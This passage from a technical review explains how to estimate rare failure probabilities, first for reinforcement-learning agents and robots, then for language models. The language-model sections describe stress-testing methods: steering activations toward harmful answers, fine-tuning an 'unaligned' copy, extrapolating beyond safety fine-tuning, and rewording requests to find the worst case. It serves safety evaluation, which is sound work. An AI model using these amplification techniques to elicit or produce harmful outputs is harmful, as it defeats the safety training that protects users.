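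Finding a single failure is much easier than estimating p. The fastest way is to run the agent repeatedly from its worst start, which here takes 100 runs on average, compared with 91,000 for plain simulation. The same perfect predictor therefore speeds up the search about 900-fold but the estimate only ninefold. The speedup for estimation can hardly exceed the one for search. If no start fails with probability above f_max, then M is at least p/√f_max, so the relative variance of one run is at least 1/f_max − 1.

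This ceiling applies only when the tester controls just the starting position. The corridor has only one starting position, so a predictor over starting positions would save nothing there, no matter how much changing the step probabilities saves.

### Sampling with a learned predictor

Uesato and colleagues draw from the square-root proposal by rejection sampling:

1. The program draws a start x from P and accepts it with probability √f̂(x). If it rejects x, it draws another.
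2. It runs the agent from the accepted start and records whether the run fails.
3. If the run fails, it adds 1/√f̂(x) to a running total S.
4. After n runs, it averages √f̂ over a much larger number of fresh starts from P. This average M̂ estimates the normalising constant, and the estimate of p is M̂ · S/n.

In the example, the program would draw about 910 starts for every one it accepts. The amount of computation is still manageable because the program runs the agent only from accepted starts.

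The estimate is unbiased as long as f̂ is positive wherever failure is possible. Only the ratios of f̂ between starts affect the estimate, because a constant factor cancels between M̂ and S and changes only the number of rejections. Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than 1/2, and suggest a larger one if f̂ tends to be too high and a smaller one if it tends to be too low.

### Training on weaker agents

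Running the finished agent from many starts and fitting a classifier to the outcomes can produce too few failures to train f̂. The humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so running it for about 300,000 episodes, as many as its whole training took, would produce about three failures. The staged version of the cross-entropy method does not help either, because it needs a score for how close each run came to failure, and the only recorded outcome is whether the agent failed.

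Uesato and colleagues instead use failures from the agent's own training, when it was weaker, so the predictor needs no new runs. They leave out the earliest part of training, when the agent failed all the time. Each training episode gives a start x, an outcome and a description θ of the agent at that time. θ consists of how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training procedure added to the agent's actions. The predictor learns the probability of failure from x and θ, and the tester then sets θ to the values for the finished agent.

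This can work, for example, when f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ), where g measures the difficulty of the start and h the weakness of the agent. An agent that fails 1,000 times as often as the finished agent provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The data may provide little information about h for the finished agent, but h is the same for every start and cancels in the estimate.

### Finding failures in driving and humanoid agents

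In the driving experiments, an agent steers a simulated racing car, x is the shape of the track, and failure is any collision with a wall. In the humanoid experiments, x is a standing pose, and the agent fails if the body falls. To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest f̂, and repeats this until a run fails. The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets:

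| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |
| Reduction | 198-fold (65 to 250) | 3,100-fold (2,100 to 3,800) |

The time savings are smaller because training the predictor takes 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including training, the median search was 27 times faster than plain simulation for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where plain simulation would have needed 77 hours. Drawing ten times as many candidates for each run made the search about twice as efficient.

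### Estimating the failure probability

For risk estimation, Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to estimate p within a factor of 3 with 95 percent probability. The driving agent needed 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 with plain simulation, a 14-fold reduction. The humanoid needed 15,000 runs with the predictor and 510,000 with plain simulation, a 34-fold reduction. These reductions are far smaller than those for failure search, as in the example with risky and ordinary starts.

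A factor of 3 is also a loose standard. Plain simulation meets it with about five expected failures but needs a hundred for a relative error of 10 percent. The experiments don't show how large the reduction would be at that precision.

Uesato and colleagues take these results as evidence that the predictor covered all the important failures, since missing some would have made the estimates vary wildly. The inference is fair here because they had measured p separately, with 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. A tester who needs the method because failures are rare cannot do enough plain runs to make this check.

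They also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. With plain simulation, 36 of the 50 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so the tester could only pick one of them at random. Using the predictor, they found a version that failed less than a third as often. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

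### When new failures differ from old ones

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its predecessors. The 2018 paper tests this fairly directly in one comparison, which reran the humanoid agent without a predictor from the exact poses that had caused failures in training. Finding a failure took a median of 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 from random poses, so old failures did help to find new ones. But for one of the five agents, none of the old poses caused a failure any more. That agent still failed from other poses, which the predictor could find only by generalising.

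A later experiment in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the controller of a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, before and after retraining on terrain where it was likely to fail. In 119,920 paired runs, the new controller succeeded in 681 where the old one had failed, and failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded. Some of these reversals are due to chance, and the test favoured terrain that a predictor rated as risky. Even so, the improved controller's failures are not just a subset of the old one's.

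Adding a second group to the earlier example shows how an unfamiliar failure affects the estimate. This group is another 0.1 percent of starts, which also fail with probability 10⁻², but only in the finished agent. The predictor's training data contains none of these failures, and it gives the new group a value of 10⁻⁸. The true p is now about 2.1×10⁻⁵, and the new group accounts for almost half of it.

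In 100,000 runs, the program records about 91 failures from the familiar risky starts. The new group produces only one failure per 1.1 million runs, compared with one per 100,000 under plain simulation. In 83 percent of experiments, only the familiar starts fail. The estimate is then about 1.0×10⁻⁵, less than half the true value, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.8×10⁻⁵ to 1.2×10⁻⁵. If a run from the new group does fail, its large weight raises the estimate to about 1.2×10⁻⁴, nearly six times the true value. If f̂ is exactly 0 on the new group, the program never tests it, and more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

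Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and offer several safeguards. One is that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the probability of failure. This helps only if f̂ is too high on the new failures relative to the familiar ones, because a uniform overestimate cancels out.

The humanoid predictor has a better safeguard. It compares a pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training data and moves its output towards 1/2 when none of them is close, so unfamiliar poses get many runs. This does not protect against poses that earlier agents handled well but the finished agent does not.

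A smaller exponent also helps. With 1/4 instead of 1/2, the new group in the example would produce a failure about every 320,000 runs.

Their last suggestion is to run plain simulation alongside the predictor and use the plain estimate if the plain runs include several failures. This at most doubles the computation compared with plain simulation. But plain estimates selected because they include several failures are too high on average. Fixing the share of plain runs in advance, as in a defensive mixture, avoids this bias.

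Learning from the current system instead of its predecessors avoids the assumption that their failures are related, but it can still miss some failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three failure regions, where adaptive methods easily overlook the third.

### Evaluating a quadruped robot

He et al. estimated the failure probability of the original Go2 controller as 3.58×10⁻⁴ from 119,990 weighted runs. Failures included falls, hard collisions and getting stuck. Unlike Uesato et al., they control part of the randomness during the run, because the simulator places a new bump or hollow in front of the robot at each step. A small neural network scores 10,000 possible shapes and positions given the robot's current state. If any score exceeds 0.3, the simulator normally draws the terrain in proportion to the scores,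 with a 1 percent chance of drawing uniformly instead. If no score exceeds 0.3, it draws uniformly.

This made failures much more frequent. The new controller avoided 681 of the old controller's failures, and these alone occurred in 0.57 percent of the paired runs, 16 times the estimated failure probability. Plain simulation would have produced about 43 failures in as many runs, giving a relative error of about 15 percent. The gain in precision also depends on how much the weights vary.

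The 1 percent uniform share applies at every step instead of once per run, so each terrain that the network wrongly scores near 0 can multiply the weight by up to 100. He and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded runs and so cannot add a kind of failure that none of them contained. They note that the intervals also ignore uncertainty about the learned model.

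After six rounds of retraining, the estimated failure probability had fallen to 2.43×10⁻⁴. The final system combines the original controller with a specialist that takes over when the risk score is high, and lowering the takeover threshold reduced the estimate to 1.47×10⁻⁴. But the same network selected the training terrain, decided when the specialist took over and chose the test terrain. On terrain where the network underestimates the risk, the specialist gets little practice and seldom takes over, and the test includes few samples. An independent check would be feasible. With 120,000 uniformly sampled runs for each controller, the expected numbers of failures are 43 and 18, a difference of about three standard errors.

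In a separate experiment, a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. The weighted failure rate fell from 11.2 percent (95 percent interval 6.2 to 16.7) to 3.7 percent (1.3 to 6.6), but each policy had only 50 trials. Weighting reduced the effective sample size of the 50 trials to 12.4.

### Tests of driving policies

He and colleagues adapted their method from work on self-driving cars, where the required failure probabilities are even harder to verify. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The crash probability must then be below 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, certifying this takes about 300 million miles without a crash.

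Several groups have therefore used importance sampling in simulated traffic or motion planning. In 2017, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone estimated a robot's collision probability with an adaptive mixture of proposals, but Uesato and colleagues note that this required an analytic model of the environment. Shuo Feng and colleagues introduced a driving test in 2021 that combines natural and adversarial traffic. In 2025, Harrison Delecki, Sydney Katz and Mykel Kochenderfer proposed state-dependent proposals for black-box systems. Because these proposals change the disturbances during a run, they are not subject to the upper limit for a tester who controls only the starting conditions.

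Choosing only the starting conditions can be enough if they largely determine the outcome. Dietrich and colleagues tested a cruise controller that has to brake when the car in front does. They computed which starting conditions should be safe for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that brakes at only 3. They trained their predictor on the car under test and made some of the exploratory runs at random. The gap between their upper bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for plain simulation. This rate can't continue indefinitely unless the weighted results have zero variance, because the bound's sample-variance term shrinks only as 1/√n.

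### Deep statistical model checking

A formal model of the environment gives the tester access to all the randomness. Gross and Spieker used such a model to build a neural policy's whole induced chain, which requires memory for every reachable state. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues simulate the chain instead in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). At each state with an open choice, their extension of modes passes the state to the neural network and takes the action it returns. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that this method treats the network as a black box but requires a formal, executable model of the task.

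The test case is Racetrack, a game in which a car moves on a grid and has to reach the finish without hitting a wall. At each step, the network picks one of nine accelerations, which has some probability, such as 20 percent, of not taking effect. If the network picks an action that the model does not allow in the current state, the program counts this as a separate kind of failure, called stalling, instead of replacing the action with a permitted one.

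Training maximises a reward, which does not necessarily minimise the probability of a crash. In Racetrack, the agent gained 100 points for reaching the finish and lost 20 to 50 for crashing. With larger penalties, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles. Some networks were very unsafe, but the usual measures of training progress did not show this. Heat maps of the track showed where they were unsafe, which is the information a failure predictor is meant to provide. For small tracks, numerical model checking could also compute the best possible policy for comparison.

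The experiments used plain simulation with an absolute error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, which is far too coarse for failure probabilities as small as those of the humanoid or the Go2. But modes also supports importance splitting, which could start new runs from dangerous positions in the middle of the track, something a tester who can choose only the initial state cannot do.

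## Rare outputs of language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token from this distribution. The model is therefore a stochastic policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the state.

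Anyone who runs the model can read these token probabilities, so the weight of an output is easy to compute. If an agent also calls external tools, the unknown probabilities of their replies cancel, as the environment's did when the engineer changed only the robot's policy. The support condition usually holds too, because language models give every token a positive probability unless the program excludes unlikely ones.

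### Why proposals and levels are hard to build

The zero-variance proposal requires μ, which here is the probability that an unfinished output will end in failure. Computing μ means summing over all possible continuations. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens.

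A proposal can only approximate the ideal token probabilities, and small errors accumulate over the tokens of an output. Suppose that, among failing outputs, each token changes the logarithm of the weight by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The relative variance of the weights is then 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 22,000 after 1,000.

Importance splitting needs levels that mark how close an output is to failing, but many failures have only a yes-or-no label, such as whether an agent deleted important data. Stephen Zhao and others have trained functions that approximate μ and used them to decide which partial outputs to copy. But Yang and colleagues point out that for a yes-or-no failure this training needs failing examples, which are hard to obtain when failures are rare.

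The prompt and the model's output can both be random. For a fixed prompt x, the failure probability f(x) is the probability that the model's random choices lead to failure. Averaging f(x) over the prompts that users send gives the overall failure probability, just as averaging over starting conditions did for a robot. Most of the 2026 methods estimate f(x) for one prompt at a time.

### Steering the model towards harmful outputs

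A single output per prompt gives little information about f(x). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

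To estimate such probabilities with fewer outputs, they build a proposal from the model itself:

1. The program records the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples and computes the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference during generation makes harmful outputs more likely.
2. It brings the proposal closer to the original in two ways. It mixes the original model's probabilities into every step, and after a certain number of tokens it switches to the original model altogether.
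3. It selects the strength, the mixing share and the switching point by the cross-entropy criterion, using a tenth of the requests, and then uses the same proposal for all of them.

After the switch, every ratio is 1, so the weight stops changing. This helps if the first few tokens determine whether the model will comply. Because the mixing happens at every token, it limits the weights far less than a defensive mixture would.

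Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 weighted outputs with counts from 10,000 directly sampled outputs and found that the two generally agreed. In further tests on flattery and invented facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain simulation at every sample size. They estimated the overall saving at 10 to 20 times.

The direct counts are too small to check the smallest estimates, some of which are below 10⁻⁶. When f(x) = 10⁻⁴, a request's 10,000 direct outputs contain one failure on average. The comparison also leaves out requests whose direct outputs contain no failures. At this probability, that excludes 37 percent of requests, and the direct estimates for the rest are on average 58 percent too high.

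Another model, the judge, labels outputs as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flagged one harmless refusal in 100,000, the probability of a "harmful" label would be at least about 10⁻⁵ for a request that the original model almost always refuses. The steered model produces few refusals, so an estimate based on its outputs could miss these errors and be much smaller. The estimate also relies on the steered model producing the same kinds of harmful output as the original, in roughly the same proportions. The method doesn't provide a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage.

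### Retraining a copy of the model

Steering requires examples of the behaviour. Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead trains a copy of the model to fail more often and uses that copy as the proposal:

1. The program draws 128 outputs from the copy, which is identical to the original at first.
2. It adjusts the copy's weights (the numbers learned in training) to increase a training signal and reduce a penalty. If the event is that a certain token appears, the signal is the average log-probability of that token over all positions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy's next-token distribution from the original's, summed over all positions.
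3. It strengthens the penalty if the effective sample size is too small and relaxes it otherwise. Once a tenth of the outputs contain the event, it computes the effective sample size from those outputs alone.
4. After 300 rounds it stops training, draws new outputs from the copy, and computes the usual weighted estimate.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts. If a share r of the copy's outputs fail, and the importance weights of those outputs have relative variance V, the relative variance of one weighted result is

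(1 + V)/r − 1.

The signal increases r, and the penalty is meant to keep V small. Penalising V directly works poorly because V depends mostly on failing outputs that the copy rarely writes, and a batch usually contains none of them. The divergence depends mostly on outputs that the copy writes often, so it can be measured from a batch. But measuring the divergence cannot reveal a way of failing that the training signal does not reflect.

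The main tests use events whose true probability is easy to find by other means. The probability p that a token v appears is estimated by summing the model's probabilities for v at every position up to its first appearance in each ordinary output, then averaging these sums across outputs. This estimate is unbiased, and it is precise even if v never appears. It gave reference values down to 10⁻⁹, with relative errors of around 1 percent for the rarest events. Direct counts served as the reference only for a further group of events, in which a simple classifier rates the text as profane.

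The experiments covered 319 events with outputs of up to 50 tokens, on GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. The table shows how many outputs from GPT-2 each method needed for 95 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value:

| Event | Probability | Plain simulation | Retrained copy | Saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
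| One token, 50-token outputs | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three in any order | 3.7×10⁻⁶ | 0.8 million | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | none (about 150 times the cost) |

Each of the first two rows averages ten events. For one-token events in this range, the saving, including training, averaged more than 800-fold at every accuracy and output length the paper plots. With only 128 outputs after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 15).

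A factor of ten is a loose standard, because plain simulation meets it once it has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure. By the rule of three, that takes about 3/p outputs. The strictest standard in the plots is a factor of about 3.2, so the savings at a relative error of 10 percent remain unknown. The 95th percentile also leaves out the worst 5 percent of estimates, where the effect of the largest weights would appear.

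The training signal in these tests was close to ideal, because raising a token's probability is almost the same as making it appear. For real failures, Yang and colleagues suggest basing the signal on a necessary condition. If a failure requires an agent to gain extra permissions and then issue a delete command, the signal could be the probability of the delete command. The method offers no guaranteed interval, because the signal has to favour every important way of failing and, according to Yang and colleagues, the observed weights cannot certify that it does.

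### Markov chains over whole outputs

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) give each output y a score S(y) and sample from a distribution proportional to p(y) · e^(λS(y)), where a larger λ favours higher scores. They do not build a proposal that generates outputs token by token.

The program starts with one output, cuts it at a random position, and has the original model write a new ending. It always accepts the new output if λS has risen, and otherwise accepts it with probability e^(−d), where d is the decrease in λS. If all cutting positions are equally likely, the model's own probabilities cancel in this rule. The method therefore needs only the outputs and works even if a company does not disclose token probabilities.

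Repeating this for several positive and negative values of λ gives samples from both tails. A standard technique from statistical physics then combines the samples into one estimate of the original distribution, which requires estimating the normalising constant for each λ from the same samples.

The test model was TinyStories-8M, which writes children's stories, and one of the scores was the reading age that a text requires. From a single prompt, Dorman and colleagues sampled about four million 100-token outputs directly and generated a similar number of tokens with the Markov chains. The chains reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Many texts with an extreme reading age consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, yet the model assigned these texts fairly high probability.

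Direct counts can check the estimates only where direct sampling found outputs. In the far tails, doubling the chain length changed some estimates by nearly 100 percent. The 96 percent intervals come from resampling whole chains, and Dorman and colleagues warn that their coverage is not guaranteed. The estimates depend on the chains having reached every important kind of output.

The method also relies on a score that rises gradually towards failure. Yang and colleagues tested it on their one-token events, using 1.38 times as much computation as for their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but produced no hits for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

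### Extrapolating back from a less safe model

Developers often fine-tune a model to make a failure rarer, and Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, run this change in reverse. Let B(u) be the probability of next token u before fine-tuning and F(u) the probability after it. They define a family of models by

ln p_α(u) = ln B(u) + α · [ln B(u) − ln F(u)] − ln Z,

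where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the earlier one. Positive values go beyond the earlier model and should make the failure common enough to count.

Suppose one token decides whether the output fails, and the odds of failure are 1 to 1,000 before fine-tuning and 1 to 10,000 after it. Each unit of α then multiplies the odds by 10. About 1 percent of outputs fail at α = 1, about 9 percent at α = 2, and half at α = 3. While failures are fairly rare, the logarithm of the failure probability is almost a straight line in α. A tester can therefore measure its height and slope where failures are more common and extend the line to α = −1.

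Santiago Aranguri and Francisco Pernice had earlier fitted such a line to failure counts at several values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues need only one value, because the failing outputs also reveal the slope. The failure probability P(α) is the sum of p_α(y) over all failing outputs y, so

d ln P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] · d ln p_α(y)/dα,

which is the average of d ln p_α(y)/dα over failing outputs. The program computes this derivative from the token probabilities that it already has. If a share P̂ of the outputs fail at α and the estimated slope is s, the estimate for the fine-tuned model is P̂ · e^(−(α+1)s).

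The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on α. In the example with one deciding token, the extrapolated value is 4 percent too high from α = 1, 70 percent too high from α = 2, and 50 times too high from α = 3, where the curve has started to flatten. To choose α, the program first draws outputs at many values without labelling them and measures how far each distribution has moved from the earlier model. It uses these distances to estimate roughly where the curve bends, then picks a value just before the bend.

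Even below the bend, ln P is not guaranteed to be linear in α. Its curvature is the variance of d ln p_α(y)/dα among failing outputs, minus the variance of ln B − ln F under p_α, summed over the tokens of a failing output and averaged over those outputs. The line is straight only where these two terms are equal, and the batch can be used to check this only at the α where the program drew it. Small errors in the slope also matter. When extrapolating from α = 4.5, which the program chose in one case, an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate for the fine-tuned model by a factor of 3.

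### Extrapolation against reweighting

The same batch also gives an importance sampling estimate, with p_α as the proposal. This estimate does not require a straight line, but it can count only failures that were sampled from the less safe model.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared both estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, using Qwen3-8B and 1,024 labelled outputs per batch. The failures were insecure pieces of code, and each direct count contained at least five. Extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 targets, with probabilities down to a few times 10⁻⁵. For 29 of the targets the model had only to complete a short expression, and reweighting also worked well there because each failure had essentially one form. The other 12 involved whole functions that can be insecure in several ways. The table shows six of them:

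| Target | Direct estimate | Known failures also in the batch | Extrapolation ÷ direct | Reweighting ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, later checkpoint | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | 0 percent | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Task 329, earlier checkpoint | 3.9×10⁻³ | 90 percent | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Task 502, step 8 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 0 percent | 0.86 | 11 |
| Task 502, step 9 | 8.0×10⁻⁵ | 12 percent | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Task 326, later checkpoint | 9.0×10⁻⁵ | 94 percent | 1.86 | 0.80 |
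| Task 400, later checkpoint | 1.9×10⁻⁴ | 97 percent | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The third column is the share of directly observed failures whose code also appeared in the amplified batch. In the first row this share is zero, and reweighting underestimates the failure probability by a factor of about 75, with a reported 95 percent interval for the ratio of only 0.008 to 0.02. The amplified batch has again missed a route to failure, this time in an actual language model. A tester without direct counts could not know the share.

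Extrapolation did much better on that target, but partly by luck. The line for task 329 was five times too high at the earlier checkpoint and then fell too far, by a factor of about four, by the later one, so the two errors nearly cancelled.

Neither kind of interval has guaranteed coverage. The reported 95 percent intervals for the ratio contained the value 1 for seven of the 12 function targets with extrapolation and for ten with reweighting. The extrapolation intervals do not account for the curvature of the line, and the reweighting intervals do not account for forms of failure absent from the batch. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that at least one is wrong, but does not show which.

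The method mainly reduces the number of outputs that must be labelled. For the short expressions, it generated 50,200 outputs and needed labels for 14,300 of them, while importance sampling with a proposal chosen by cross-entropy needed 56,100 labelled outputs. The method also requires the token probabilities of both models.

### Failure probabilities over many prompts

A value of f(x) for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 2.0×10⁻⁴ with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewording.

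Earlier work treated the prompt as the only source of randomness. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token when inputs are drawn at random. Its importance sampling methods search for inputs that lead to this token. Each input either produces the token or does not, so f(x) is 0 or 1. The limit on efficiency gains that applied to robots with random failures therefore does not arise. But the result covers only one token and does not measure how often random sampling leads to a failure.

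*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies importance sampling to school mathematics problems that models almost always answer correctly. Varying the names and numbers in each problem gives about 100,000 versions of it. Failures cluster strongly among these versions. In one problem, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The cross-entropy method learns a separate sampling distribution for each name or number, and a defensive mixture with the uniform distribution limits the importance weights.

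The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. Savings for other combinations of model and problem ranged from none to about 17-fold. A failure here means that a majority of several answers to the same question are wrong. Savings tended to grow with the number of answers, which fits the limit on savings because a majority vote pushes f(x) towards 0 or 1. The method depends on failures clustering in this way, and according to the paper, it should work less well for single answers.

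The reference values came from repeated draws from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question. The 99 percent intervals use the normal approximation. The paper reports only settings in which at least 98 of the 100 intervals computed from repeated samples contained the reference value. A tester with a single sample cannot make this selection, so 99 percent coverage is not guaranteed. The title refers to 99.999 percent accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, but the lowest failure rates the paper gives as examples are a few in 10,000.

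Erik Jones and others used a small set of prompts in 2025 to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. If a share q of prompts have f(x) above some limit, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 10⁻⁴, this probability is 63 percent for 10,000 prompts. But a test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of containing none above the limit, so the forecast has to extrapolate from less dangerous prompts. It does this using extreme value theory, which describes the typical shapes of the far end of a distribution. The forecast holds only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the test set.

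Dorman and colleagues note that this work covered deployed Claude models. According to Angell and colleagues, it used the probability of one fixed, hand-written harmful answer to avoid the effort of estimating f(x). That answer is only one of many ways to fail, so its probability can be far below f(x), just as the route straight up the corridor accounted for only a ninth of p.

Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates of f(x) and tested the forecast on 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30 percent of the requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But the test was easy, because the second group is only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split puts rewordings of almost every original request in both groups.
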